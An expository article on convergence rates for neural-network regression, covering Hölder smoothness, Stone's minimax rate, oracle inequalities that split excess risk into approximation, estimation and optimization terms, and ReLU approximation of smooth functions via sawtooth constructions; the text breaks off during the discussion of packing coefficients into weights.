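# Approximation and Estimation Error in Neural-Network Regression: How Smoothness and Dimension Set the Rate

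## The regression problem, smoothness and the benchmark rate

Regression is the problem of predicting a number Y from a list X of d measurements, given n past examples of both. The classical approach assumes a formula, for instance that Y is a weighted sum of the measurements plus noise, and uses the data to find the weights. Györfi (2018) notes in *Nonparametric Estimations and Predictions* that if the true relation is far from linear, a linear fit has a large error at every sample size. Nonparametric regression drops the formula and assumes only that the unknown function is smooth to some degree. Neural networks, which build complicated functions by composing many simple ones, are a popular way to estimate such functions, and statisticians have been proving bounds on their error since the 1990s.

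A fitted network has two main sources of error. Even the best network of its size cannot match the target function exactly (approximation error), and we cannot tell from a finite, noisy sample which network is best (estimation error). Making the network larger reduces the approximation error but usually increases the estimation error. The best balance between the two, and how fast the total error then falls as the sample grows, depend mostly on the smoothness β of the target and the input dimension d. No method, whether or not it uses a network, can beat a benchmark rate for this problem that has been known since 1982.

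### The model and the excess risk

The data are n independent pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ) with

Yᵢ = f₀(Xᵢ) + ξᵢ.

The inputs Xᵢ come from some distribution P on the unit cube [0,1]^d. The cube is a convention, since any bounded measurements can be rescaled to fit in it. The noise terms ξᵢ are independent of the inputs, with mean zero and variance γ². The regression function f₀(x) is the average value of Y among cases with X = x. Some theorems assume more about the noise. For example, *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) assumes that it is standard normal.

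Under squared loss, the risk of a predictor f is E(Y − f(X))², its expected squared error on a fresh pair (X, Y). To see which predictor is best, write Y − f(X) as (Y − f₀(X)) + (f₀(X) − f(X)) and expand the square:

E(Y − f(X))² = E(Y − f₀(X))² + 2E[(Y − f₀(X))(f₀(X) − f(X))] + E(f₀(X) − f(X))²

= γ² + 0 + E(f(X) − f₀(X))².

The middle term vanishes because Y − f₀(X) is the noise, which averages to zero at every fixed X. So f₀ has the lowest possible risk, γ², which no amount of data can reduce. The excess risk of f is its risk minus γ², and it equals the mean squared distance between f and f₀, with the mean taken over P. The theory can therefore treat prediction and the recovery of f₀ as one problem. The identity also holds for a predictor f̂ fitted to the sample, provided that the fresh pair is independent of the sample. The excess risk of f̂ is then random, and the rates below concern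 its average over samples.

The excess risk weights errors by P, so it may be small even when the estimator is badly wrong in a region where inputs almost never fall.

### The networks and the fitting rule

A feedforward neural network passes its input through a series of layers. The activation function in most of this theory is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(t) = max(t, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. With z(0) = x, each hidden layer computes

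z(k) = σ(A(k) z(k−1) + b(k)), for k = 1, …, L,

where A(k) is a matrix, b(k) a vector, and σ acts on each coordinate separately. The output is a last weighted sum, f(x) = a·z(L) + c. The depth L is the number of hidden layers and the width N is the largest number of coordinates in any of them. (Conventions differ by one: Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, count the output layer as well.) Every function of this kind is continuous and piecewise linear.

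In a fully connected network each coordinate of a layer may depend on every coordinate of the layer before, and individual weights may still happen to be zero. If all L hidden layers have width N, the number of parameters is

W = N(d + 1) + (L − 1)N(N + 1) + N + 1,

which for a wide network with several layers is roughly N²L. With d = 4, N = 100 and L = 3 it comes to 20,801.

The class has two more restrictions. The first is that no weight may exceed a bound B in absolute value. Schmidt-Hieber sets B = 1, arguing that trained weights tend to be small in practice and that large weights would let a ReLU network easily imitate a step function. The second restriction clips the output to [−1, 1], so values above 1 become 1 and values below −1 become −1. When f₀ stays within that range, clipping never moves a prediction farther from it. A clipped ReLU network is still a ReLU network, because σ(t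 + 1) − σ(t − 1) − 1 equals the clipped value of t.

The standard rule for choosing a network from this class is the empirical risk minimizer, the member with the smallest average squared error on the training data:

f̂ minimizes (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))² over all f in the class.

The minimization is restricted to a class of functions because otherwise any function that passes through every data point, noise included, would reduce this average to zero, whatever its values between the points. Where no exact minimizer exists, Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network*, accept any network whose training loss is close enough to the lowest possible value.

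Most of the clean theorems are about the empirical risk minimizer, which is an idealization. The training loss is not convex in the weights, and Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, says that nobody knows how to compute the minimizer in applications. People instead run gradient descent from random starting weights and use the result.

### Smoothness and the size of a function class

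Guaranteeing a convergence rate requires some assumption on f₀ because, as Györfi notes, every estimator converges arbitrarily slowly for some distributions of the data. The usual assumption is that f₀ lies in a Hölder ball.

Take β > 0 and let m be the largest integer strictly below β. The Hölder ball with smoothness β and radius 1 contains the functions f on the cube such that

- f and all its partial derivatives up to order m are at most 1 in absolute value, and
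- each partial derivative g of order m satisfies |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ |x − y|^(β−m), where |x − y| is the largest coordinate difference.

For β = 1 we have m = 0, and the ball consists of the functions bounded by 1 that are Lipschitz with constant 1, meaning that their values at any two points differ by at most the distance between the points. One example is |x − 1/2| on the unit interval. For β = 2 we have m = 1, so the function and its slopes are bounded by 1 and the slopes are Lipschitz. This excludes |x − 1/2|, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 1/2, but admits x²/2. Fractional values of β describe intermediate degrees of smoothness. The square root of x has infinite slope at zero, so it is not Lipschitz on [0,1], but it belongs to the ball with β = 1/2.

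Definitions vary slightly between papers. Schmidt-Hieber bounds the sum of all these quantities, while others bound the largest. Kohler's "(p, C)-smooth" functions, where p corresponds to β, need a bound only on the variation of the highest derivatives. Changing the radius, or using the sum instead of the maximum, changes the constants but not the exponents.

How hard it is to find f₀ in a ball like this depends on how many distinguishable functions the ball contains. The ball has infinitely many members, so we count them only up to a resolution ε. An ε-cover of a class is a finite list of functions such that every member of the class is within ε of some function on the list, where the distance between two functions is their largest absolute difference over the cube. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list, and its logarithm is the metric entropy. Up to a constant factor,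 metric entropy is the number of bits needed to specify a member of the class to within ε.

*Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) starts from a classical estimate that the entropy of the Hölder ball is of order ε^(−d/β). A counting argument shows why, at least for β ≤ 1. We can cut the cube into about ε^(−d/β) cells of side ε^(1/β). Inside each cell f varies by at most ε, so one rounded value per cell approximates it to within order ε. Neighbouring cells have nearly equal values, so after the first cell, each new one has only a few possible values. The list therefore has about c^(number of cells) entries for some constant c, and its logarithm is of the order of the number of cells. The list cannot be much shorter, because putting a small bump of height proportional to ε in each cell, pointing up or down, gives 2^(number of cells) functions in the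 ball, and any two of them differ by order ε somewhere.

For comparison, linear functions with bounded coefficients have an entropy of order (d + 1) log(1/ε), which grows very slowly as ε shrinks. For the Hölder ball at ε = 0.1 and d = 4, the entropy is of order 10,000 when β = 1 and 100 when β = 2. The exponent depends only on the ratio d/β, so doubling the dimension has the same effect as halving the smoothness.

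### The benchmark rate

An estimator can always get lucky. The rule "predict zero everywhere" is unbeatable if f₀ happens to be zero. The minimax criterion blocks this by scoring each estimator on its worst target in the class:

minimax risk = min over estimators f̂ of [ max over f₀ in the class of E(f̂(X) − f₀(X))² ].

The outer minimum ranges over every procedure that turns n data points into a function, including ones that nobody could compute. The minimax rate is the speed at which this quantity falls as n grows, ignoring constant factors. For the Hölder ball, with inputs spread evenly over the cube, it is

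n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The result comes from Stone (1982), *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*. Stone considered the more general problem of estimating a derivative of f₀ of order m, with error measured in an L^q norm, and showed that the optimal rate is n^(−(β−m)/(2β+d)) for every finite q. Setting m = 0 and q = 2 gives the rate for the root-mean-square error of estimating f₀ itself, and squaring it gives the rate above. A logarithm enters only when q = ∞, where the error is the largest gap at any point and n is replaced by n/log n. The benchmark for excess risk therefore has no logarithmic factor, and it took years for results on neural networks to match that.

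The exponent lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1, the exponent for a model with a fixed number of parameters, only as β goes to infinity.

Proving that no estimator beats this rate requires a separate argument. It is easy to believe that the rate is attainable, because a very crude method attains it when β ≤ 1. The method divides the cube into cells of side h and predicts, at any x, the average of the Yᵢ whose inputs fell in the same cell as x. This estimator is called a regressogram and dates back to John Tukey in 1947. Its error has two sources.

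The first is bias. The average mixes values of f₀ from all over the cell, and within a cell f₀ varies by at most h^β, so the squared bias is at most h^(2β). The second is variance. With evenly spread inputs a cell holds about n·h^d points, and the average of that many noise terms has variance γ²/(n·h^d). Dropping constants, the excess risk is about

h^(2β) + 1/(n·h^d).

Larger cells increase the first term and decrease the second. Their sum is smallest, up to a constant, when the two terms are equal, which means h^(2β+d) = 1/n, or h = n^(−1/(2β+d)). Substituting this h back into the sum gives Stone's rate, n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

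Györfi proves the case β = 1 in full, for any input distribution on a bounded set. For a target with Lipschitz constant C, the risk is at most a constant times (γ² + max f₀²)/(n·h^d), plus d·C²·h². The max f₀² term covers empty cells, where the estimate is zero by convention. The best h is then of order n^(−1/(d+2)), which gives a risk of order n^(−2/(d+2)).

The trade-off also shows up on a small scale. Györfi simulated 200 points on the interval [−1, 1] and ran the regressogram with different cell widths. At h = 0.03, with about three points per cell, the squared error was 0.062. At h = 0.1 it was 0.0036, and at h = 0.5, with only four cells, it went back up to 0.013. (The target in this example has a jump, so it belongs to no Hölder ball, but it makes the point.)

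Plain averages cannot exploit smoothness beyond β = 1, because a constant differs from a sloping function by order h however gentle the curvature. Fitting a polynomial of degree m in each cell solves this. By Taylor's theorem, a suitable polynomial is within order h^β of f₀, and the variance stays at order 1/(n·h^d) because the number of coefficients per cell does not depend on n. The same calculation then gives the same formula for every β. Many of the ReLU network constructions in this field also work by reproducing local polynomials.

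### The curse of dimensionality

The dimension sits in the denominator of the exponent, and it does a lot of damage there. If the risk falls exactly as n^(−2β/(2β+d)), cutting it tenfold takes 10^(1 + d/(2β)) times as much data. The constant in front of the rate cancels in this ratio. For β = 2 the numbers are:

| Input dimension d | Exponent 4/(4+d) | Extra data for a tenfold cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
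| 1 | 0.80 | 18 times |
| 4 | 0.50 | 100 times |
| 10 | 0.29 | about 3,200 times |
| 20 | 0.17 | 10^6 times |
| 100 | 0.04 | 10^26 times |

At d = 4 the required sample size is large but attainable. At d = 100 no data set could be large enough, and 100 inputs is not many, since a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784. More smoothness would help, but β would have to be 50 to bring the exponent back up to one half at d = 100.

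This is the curse of dimensionality, a phrase Richard Bellman coined in work on dynamic programming. Halving each side of a 100-dimensional cube produces 2^100 cells, about 10^30, so practically every cell is empty and a new input has no near neighbours to average over. Smoothness lets us infer the function's values only close to the data points, and in high dimension almost every new input is far from them.

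Schmidt-Hieber calls the resulting rates "extremely slow" and judges that even the huge samples common in deep learning are far too small to make up for them. Switching methods does not help, because the minimax rate is already that of the best possible method. If the target is assumed only to be β-smooth, a neural network faces the same limit as the regressogram. Kohler concludes that the only way to avoid the curse of dimensionality is to assume more about the structure of f₀, for example that it is a sum of functions of one variable each. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) adds the option of assuming more about the inputs, such as that they lie on a surface of much lower dimension than d.

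## How excess risk splits into approximation, estimation and optimization terms

The regressogram has an explicit formula, so we could work out its bias and variance directly. A fitted network has none, so we have to bound its excess risk using only the fact that its training loss is low. The resulting bound, called an oracle inequality, compares the fitted network with the one that an oracle who knew f₀ would pick, which is the network in the class closest to f₀. The fitted network does nearly as well, apart from a penalty for the size of the class and another for imperfect training.

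The derivation below simplifies the proofs of Schmidt-Hieber and Ou and Bölcskei, which share most of their steps. For any function f, write

D(f) = E(f(X) − f₀(X))² and Dₙ(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(Xᵢ) − f₀(Xᵢ))².

D(f) is the excess risk of f, which is its squared distance from f₀, and Dₙ(f) is the same squared distance averaged over the training inputs. Let f* be the function in the class closest to f₀, and let ε be the approximation error, so that D(f*) = ε². Let Δ be the optimization gap, which is how much the training loss of f̂ exceeds the lowest training loss in the class, averaged over samples. If f̂ is the empirical risk minimizer, Δ = 0.

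### From training loss to excess risk

**Compare f̂ with f\*.** No function in the class has a training loss below the minimum, and that includes f*. So

(1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − f̂(Xᵢ))² ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − f*(Xᵢ))² + gap.

Now substitute Yᵢ = f₀(Xᵢ) + ξᵢ and expand both squares. The terms ξᵢ² appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

Dₙ(f̂) ≤ Dₙ(f*) + (2/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ(f̂(Xᵢ) − f*(Xᵢ)) + gap.

**Isolate the noise.** Next we average over samples. Since f* does not depend on the data, Dₙ(f*) averages to ε². For the same reason ξᵢf*(Xᵢ) averages to zero, as does ξᵢf₀(Xᵢ), so we may swap f* for f₀ inside the noise term:

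E Dₙ(f̂) ≤ ε² + Δ + 2E T(f̂), where T(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ(f(Xᵢ) − f₀(Xᵢ)).

T(f) averages to zero for a fixed f, but not for f̂, because we chose f̂ using the noisy data. T(f̂) measures how much f̂ fits the noise. If f̂ passes through every data point, then f̂(Xᵢ) − f₀(Xᵢ) is ξᵢ and T(f̂) averages γ², the noise variance.

The class contains infinitely many candidates for f̂, so we replace it with a finite list f₁, …, f_M that covers it at resolution δ. Some function on the list is within δ of f̂. Using it in place of f̂ changes T by at most δ times the average of |ξᵢ|, which is at most γδ in expectation.

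Suppose that the noise is normal. Then for a fixed function on the list, and given the inputs, T(fⱼ) is normal with mean zero and variance γ²Dₙ(fⱼ)/n. We can write it as

T(fⱼ) = γ √(Dₙ(fⱼ)/n) · Zⱼ, with Zⱼ standard normal.

The noise therefore moves T(fⱼ) in proportion to the distance between fⱼ and f₀.

**A concentration bound and a union bound control all the Zⱼ at once.** We need this because we do not know in advance which fⱼ will be near f̂. A single standard normal variable exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most 2exp(−t²/2). The probability that at least one of M such variables does so is at most M times that, which becomes small once t² is somewhat larger than 2 log M. Schmidt-Hieber's version of this calculation bounds the expected value of the largest Zⱼ² by 3 log M + 1. For a million functions, this bound is only about 42. This slow growth with M is why these theorems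 contain the logarithm of the covering number rather than the covering number itself.

Write r = E Dₙ(f̂) and v = γ²(3 log M + 1)/n. With the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and provided that log M ≤ n, the pieces combine to

r ≤ ε² + Δ + 6γδ + 2√(rv).

**Absorb part of the risk on the left.** The unknown r appears on both sides. But 2√(rv) ≤ r/2 + 2v, because the difference between the two sides is a perfect square. Moving r/2 to the left and doubling gives

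r ≤ 2ε² + 2Δ + 12γδ + 4v.

**We now extend the bound from the training inputs to new ones**, because the excess risk measures error at new inputs. A function could in principle be accurate at all n training inputs and wrong elsewhere. Suppose that f₀ and every function in the class take values in [−1, 1], and that a function fⱼ on the list has D(fⱼ) = μ. Then (fⱼ(X) − f₀(X))² lies between 0 and 4 and has mean μ, so its variance is at most 4μ. Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the fluctuations of an average in terms of the variance of its terms, then shows that Dₙ(fⱼ) falls below μ/2 with probability at most exp(−nμ/38). By another union bound, almost certainly every function on the list whose excess risk is well above 38(log M)/n satisfies Dₙ(fⱼ) ≥ D(fⱼ)/2. The bound therefore loses a constant factor in this step and gains another term of order (log M)/n.

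### The theorem and what its hypotheses do

Ou and Bölcskei's Theorem 4.1 packages the result as follows. Suppose that the class contains a function within ε of f₀ in root-mean-square distance, with ε < 1/2, and that the training loss of f̂ is within ε² of the lowest in the class. Let M(ε²) be the covering number of the class at resolution ε², and let R be a bound on the absolute values of f₀ and of every function in the class. If the noise is normal with variance γ², then

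E D(f̂) ≤ C(1 + γ² + R²) · (ε² + (log M(ε²) + 1)/n),

where C is a universal constant.

The smoothness of f₀ enters only through ε, and the proof does not require the class to consist of neural networks. Ou and Bölcskei point out that the same reasoning covers other estimators, such as sparse combinations of functions from a fixed dictionary. The proof does require us to fix the class before seeing the data, since otherwise f* would depend on the noise.

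The condition on the training loss does not require exact minimization. Once the loss is within ε² of its minimum, reducing it further improves only the constant.

Boundedness matters in the last step. The class might contain a network that equals f₀ except for a spike of height H on a region with probability 1/n. A sample of n inputs misses that region about 37% of the time, in which case the training data cannot distinguish the network from f₀. Its excess risk is H²/n. If all values lie in [−1, 1], H is at most 2 and the excess risk is at most 4/n, but without a bound on H the excess risk can be arbitrarily large. This is one reason theorists clip the network's output.

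The proof uses normality only to bound how often the noise takes extreme values. *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for noise whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Several older oracle inequalities assumed that Y is bounded, which excludes normal noise, as Schmidt-Hieber notes.

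The resolution is ε² rather than ε because δ enters the bound linearly, as γδ. For networks with bounded weights, using the finer resolution adds little to the metric entropy, which grows only logarithmically as the resolution gets finer.

The constants are large. Ou and Bölcskei's proof gives C = 1200, so with γ = R = 1 the multiplier is 3600. The squared distance between two functions with values in [−1, 1] is at most 4, so the bound is uninformative until n is at least about 900 times log M. Li and colleagues prove a bound of 4ε², plus three times the optimization gap, plus (83 + 37γ²)(log(2M) + 1)/n, where M is the size of a finer cover, but only on finite sets of inputs. At γ = 1 their bound becomes informative when n passes roughly 30 times log M. That is much better, but these inequalities are still suited to deriving rates, not to predicting the error of a particular network.

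### Why the estimation term is V/n and not its square root

Write V for the log covering number at the resolution that matters, which is the capacity of the class. There is a shorter route to a bound on the excess risk, and it gives a worse answer. Let U be the largest difference between training loss and risk over the whole class. Then for the empirical risk minimizer

risk of f̂ ≤ training loss of f̂ + U ≤ training loss of f* + U ≤ risk of f* + 2U.

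An average of n independent terms fluctuates by about 1/√n, and the largest of M such fluctuations is about √((log M)/n). So the excess risk is at most ε² plus a constant times √(V/n). With V = 100 and n = 10,000, V/n is 0.01 but √(V/n) is 0.1. Reducing √(V/n) to 0.01 would take a million observations.

The shortcut is wasteful because it allows every function in the class the same fluctuation, including those very close to f₀. Consider a function at root-mean-square distance r from f₀. Its risk is higher than that of f₀ by r². Noise can make it look better than it is on the training data, but only by about γr√(V/n), since we saw above that T(f) scales with the distance. The noise can hide the function's disadvantage only if

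r² < γr√(V/n), which means r² < γ²V/n.

So any function that noise could lead us to choose over f₀ has an excess risk of at most about γ²V/n. Excess risk grows with the square of the distance from f₀, while the apparent advantage that noise can give a function grows only in proportion to that distance. This is what people mean when they attribute the fast term to the curvature of squared loss. The risk is a parabola with its minimum at f₀, so functions that are hard to tell apart from f₀ also have little excess risk.

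The same thing happens when passing to new inputs. For a finite list of M functions, Ou and Bölcskei compare the true average of a bounded non-negative quantity with twice its sample average. The true average exceeds twice the sample average by at most order (log M)/n for every function on the list. Comparing it with the sample average itself would give a bound of order √((log M)/n), and they call the improvement fundamental for their purpose.

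The drawback is a constant factor in front of ε². In Schmidt-Hieber's version, this factor is (1 + η)² for any η between 0 and 1. We can bring it as close to 1 as we like, but the estimation term grows like 1/η. A fixed constant in front of ε² does not change the rate in n, whereas the square root would give a slower rate after balancing.

### What happens when training fails

Ou and Bölcskei assume the optimization gap away by requiring it to be at most ε². Schmidt-Hieber keeps it in the bound and also shows that it belongs there. His Theorem 2 concerns networks with L hidden layers, at most s nonzero weights, no weight above 1 in absolute value, and outputs between −F and F, where F ≥ 1 also bounds f₀. For every η in (0, 1],

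(1 − η)²Δ − τ ≤ E D(f̂) ≤ (1 + η)²(ε∞² + Δ) + τ,

where ε∞ is the approximation error measured by the largest gap at any point, and

τ = C(η) · F² · (s + 1) · log(n(s + 1)^L d)/n.

The term τ is the estimation term, roughly the number of active weights times L, divided by n, up to logarithms. (Li and colleagues note that Schmidt-Hieber and Vu published a correction in 2024 to the grid of weights in the covering lemma behind it. Ou and Bölcskei's own covering bound for sparse networks has the same form.)

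The upper bound comes from the derivation above, with Δ carried along. The lower bound comes from comparing f̂ with the true empirical risk minimizer f̃ instead of f*. The same expansion gives an exact identity:

E Dₙ(f̂) − E Dₙ(f̃) = Δ + 2E T(f̂) − 2E T(f̃).

We already know both noise terms are small. Even the best-fitting network in the class can have a lower training loss than f₀ only by fitting noise, which reduces the loss by at most about V/n. So if the training loss of f̂ is far above the minimum, noise cannot explain the gap, and f̂ must be far from f₀.

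Suppose training stalls at Δ = 0.1, with η = 1/2 and τ = 0.001. The excess risk is then at least 0.25 × 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.024 and at most 0.226 plus 2.25 times the squared approximation error. More data would shrink τ, but the lower bound would stay near 0.025 unless Δ shrank too. Schmidt-Hieber's main theorem shows that, for targets built by composing simpler functions, the excess risk is of the same order as Δ once Δ exceeds a constant times the rate that the empirical risk minimizer achieves. A network estimator therefore attains the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, only if it comes close to minimizing the training loss.

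This is difficult to apply because the gap depends on the lowest training loss in the class, which is unknown. The lower bound is also uninformative when τ is larger than Δ, which is always the case for networks with many more active weights than data points, once the logarithms and constants are included. So it does not show that stopping training early must hurt a very large network. The bounds also do not determine how small a gap gradient descent achieves.

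### Approximation and estimation against bias and variance

Many people learn a different decomposition first. Let f̄(x) be the average prediction at x over all possible training samples. Then

E D(f̂) = E(f̄(X) − f₀(X))² + E(f̂(X) − f̄(X))².

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. This decomposition is exact and holds for any estimator, whether or not we chose it from a class of functions. Bias and variance are defined relative to the average fitted function f̄, while approximation and estimation errors are defined relative to f*, the best function in the class, which can be very different from f̄.

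The split into approximation and estimation error can differ greatly from the split into squared bias and variance. Suppose f₀ is zero everywhere, the class contains only the constants +1 and −1, and the noise is symmetric. Empirical risk minimization then picks each constant half of the time, and its excess risk is always 1. All of this is approximation error, since no choice from the class could have done better. But the average prediction is zero, so the bias is zero and the whole excess risk is variance. The average prediction lies outside the class, and we should expect this for networks too, because the average of two networks of width N is generally not a network of width N.

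Bias can also arise when the approximation error is zero. If the class contains f₀ but the training procedure ignores the data and always returns the zero function, the procedure has no variance and its error is all bias. In our decomposition, this error comes from the optimization gap.

For some estimators the two decompositions agree. Schmidt-Hieber gives an exact calculation for wavelet series, which write f₀ as a sum of fixed building blocks, each concentrated at its own location and scale. With evenly spread inputs, we can estimate each block's coefficient without bias, and we set all but finitely many coefficients to zero. The excess risk is then the sum of the variances of the estimated coefficients plus the sum of the squares of the omitted coefficients. The second sum is both the squared bias and the squared approximation error. Each estimated coefficient has a variance of at least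 1/n when the noise variance is 1, so keeping K coefficients adds at least K/n to the excess risk. The average fitted function is the best approximation here because the fitted functions form a linear space and the coefficient estimates are unbiased, neither of which is true for networks.

Papers on networks often use "bias" and "variance" interchangeably with "approximation error" and "estimation error". Schmidt-Hieber, for example, describes his choice of s as balancing "the squared bias and the variance", but in the proof he balances the approximation error and the covering term.

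### Other losses

For a general loss, the excess risk is still the expected loss of f minus the lowest possible expected loss, but the best predictor depends on the loss. For absolute error, it is the median of Y given X. For quantile loss at level q, which weights each unit of underestimation by q and each unit of overestimation by 1 − q, it is the q-th quantile of Y given X. For logistic loss with two categories, it is the log-odds of one category against the other given X.

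Much of the derivation still holds. We can compare training losses as before, and if the loss is Lipschitz in the prediction, a cover of the class gives a cover of the corresponding losses. But excess risk no longer equals squared distance. We used that equality for two purposes, and each now requires its own assumption.

To show that a small distance between f* and f₀ gives a small excess risk, Kengne and Wade (2025), in *A general framework for deep learning*, assume that near the best predictor the excess risk is at most a constant times E|f(X) − f₀(X)|^κ. Every Lipschitz loss satisfies this with κ = 1, so the approximation error enters as ε rather than ε². The better value κ = 2 holds for logistic loss and, when the noise is symmetric, for Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. In these cases they obtain the familiar rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)), multiplied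 by (log n)³.

The other purpose was the fast estimation term, which needs the opposite inequality, that the excess risk is at least a constant times the squared distance. Without it, the square root can be unavoidable. Suppose we use absolute error, Y is 1 with probability 1/2 + h and 0 otherwise, and we must choose between the constant predictions 0 and 1. If h is positive, predicting 0 has an excess risk of 2h. If h could equally well be negative, we have to learn its sign from the data, which takes about 1/h² observations. So with n observations, there are values of h near 1/√n for which we will often choose wrongly and have an excess risk of order 1/√n, even though the class has only two members. Under squared loss, choosing wrongly between 1/2 + h and 1/2 − h gives an excess risk of only 4h², which is of order 1/n for these values of h.

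Quantile loss is piecewise linear, without curvature, but averaging over Y adds some. Moving a prediction a small distance t from the true quantile raises the risk by about t²/2 times the density of Y at that quantile. If the density stays above a positive constant near the quantile for every x, the fast term V/n applies. If Y rarely falls near its quantile, the data provide little information about where the quantile is, and the guarantee weakens.

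With logistic loss, the curvature at a predicted probability p is p(1 − p). Its minimum is about 0.197 if we clip the log-odds to [−1, 1] and about 0.0066 if we clip them to [−5, 5], so the constant in the bound gets worse quickly as we allow more confident predictions. When the true probability of a category is exactly 0 or 1, the target log-odds are infinite and the argument for bounded targets does not apply.

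### Dependent data

In a time series the pairs (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) are not independent, so the concentration bounds above no longer hold as stated. Kengne and Wade instead assume a Bernstein-type inequality that allows for dependence, in which a smaller number, the effective sample size, replaces n. The cover and the union bound then work as before, and the effective sample size also replaces n in the final rate.

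The reduction in effective sample size depends on how quickly the dependence between observations fades as the time between them grows. In a strongly mixing series, events far apart in time are nearly independent. If the remaining dependence decays exponentially, the effective sample size is n/(log n)², which worsens the rate only by logarithmic factors. For the Hölder ball with κ = 2, (log n)³ becomes (log n)⁵. Under a stricter condition called φ-mixing, the dependence does not worsen the rate.

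When the dependence fades more slowly, the exponent in the rate gets worse. Under what Kengne and Wade call subexponential mixing, the effective sample size is n^(ρ/(ρ+1)), where a larger ρ means the dependence fades faster. With ρ = 1/2 this is the cube root of n, so up to constants a million observations give the same guarantee as 100 independent ones. For β = 2 and d = 4, the rate drops from n^(−1/2) to n^(−1/6), up to logarithms. Kengne and Wade claim minimax optimality only when the effective sample size is within a logarithmic factor of n.

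## The approximation term: how error falls as a network grows

The target affects the oracle inequality only through ε, its distance from the closest function in the network class. To get a rate in n, we need to know how fast ε falls for the worst target in the Hölder ball as networks get wider or deeper. Most theorems measure ε by the largest gap between the two functions on the cube. The root-mean-square distance never exceeds this gap, whatever the input distribution P, so we can square a bound on the gap and use it directly in the oracle inequality.

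### Taylor polynomials on small cells

Like the refined regressogram, the standard construction starts with K^d cells of side 1/K and a polynomial on each. Here the polynomial is the Taylor polynomial of the target f at a corner of the cell. Its degree is the largest integer strictly below β, and its error is at most a constant times K^(−β). For d = 1 and β = 2, the polynomial is a tangent line and the error is at most 1/(2K²), which is 0.005 for ten cells.

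Each polynomial has a fixed number of coefficients (five when d = 4 and β = 2), so the total number of coefficients is proportional to K^d. If a network could store each coefficient in one weight and needed few other weights, it would have W ≈ K^d parameters and an error of order K^(−β) = W^(−β/d).

For each input x, the network has to find the cell containing x and retrieve its coefficients. It then computes the polynomial's powers and products of coordinates, multiplies them by the coefficients and adds the results. In *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, Yarotsky (2016) handles the cells with bump functions. Each grid point has a bump that equals 1 near the point and 0 at distance 1/K or more, and the bumps add up to 1 everywhere. The approximation is the sum of the bumps, each multiplied by the Taylor polynomial at its grid point.

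For whole-number β, Yarotsky bounds the error of this sum by 2^d · d^β/β! · K^(−β). With d = 4 and β = 2, the constant is 128, and we need K = 36, or about 1.9 million grid points, to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Because the bumps add up to 1, we can drop the factor 2^d from the bound, and then K = 9, or 10,000 grid points, is enough. Both bounds give the same rate, so we can learn little from the rate alone about how large a network we need.

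What remains is multiplication. A product of two variables is not piecewise linear, so a ReLU network can only approximate it.

### Squaring with sawtooth functions

Three ReLU units can compute the hat function

g(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − 1/2) + 2σ(x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying g to its own output gives g₂(x) = g(g(x)), a sawtooth with two teeth. Another application gives g₃ with four teeth, and every further layer doubles the number. Yarotsky took this sawtooth from a 2015 paper by Matus Telgarsky and noticed that sawtooths add up to a parabola.

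Start with the straight line x, which agrees with x² at 0 and 1 but is too high by 1/4 at the midpoint. Subtracting g(x)/4 corrects the midpoint and leaves the endpoints alone. Now we have two intervals, each with a chord that lies above the parabola. At the midpoint of an interval of length h the chord is too high by h²/4, and this amount is the same in every interval because the curvature of x² is constant. A sawtooth with one tooth per interval therefore corrects all the midpoints at once. After m steps,

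x² ≈ x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m,

where g₁ = g, and the error is at most 4^(−(m+1)). For x = 0.3, where the right answer is 0.09, the steps are:

| Sawtooth layers m | g_m(0.3) | Approximation of 0.3² | Largest error on [0,1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.09375 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.090625 | 0.00098 |

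Ten layers reduce the error to about 1/4,000,000. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) fits the whole computation into layers of at most five units, with a channel that carries x forward unchanged. A network with a single hidden layer would need several hundred units to reach the same accuracy, because each unit adds only one bend to the network's graph.

A network that can approximate squares can also approximate products, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. It can approximate longer products by chaining these multiplications. Each multiplication takes about log(1/ε) layers and weights for an accuracy of ε.

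Yarotsky's full network evaluates the polynomials for all grid points in parallel, so it has about ε^(−d/β) · log(1/ε) parameters and log(1/ε) layers. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019), in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*, removed the extra logarithm from the parameter count. Their network looks up the coefficients first and then runs a single set of multiplications shared by all cells. With W parameters and about log W layers, its error is of order W^(−β/d) for every β > 0. At β = 2, halving the error takes 4 times as many parameters when d = 4 and 2^50 times as many when d = 100.

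### Packing many coefficients into one weight

So far each coefficient has had its own weight, stored to about log(1/ε) binary digits. But a weight is a real number with unlimited digits, so in theory it can store many coefficients. Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, used this to make the error fall faster than W^(−β/d) for β ≤ 1, and Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk did the same for every β.

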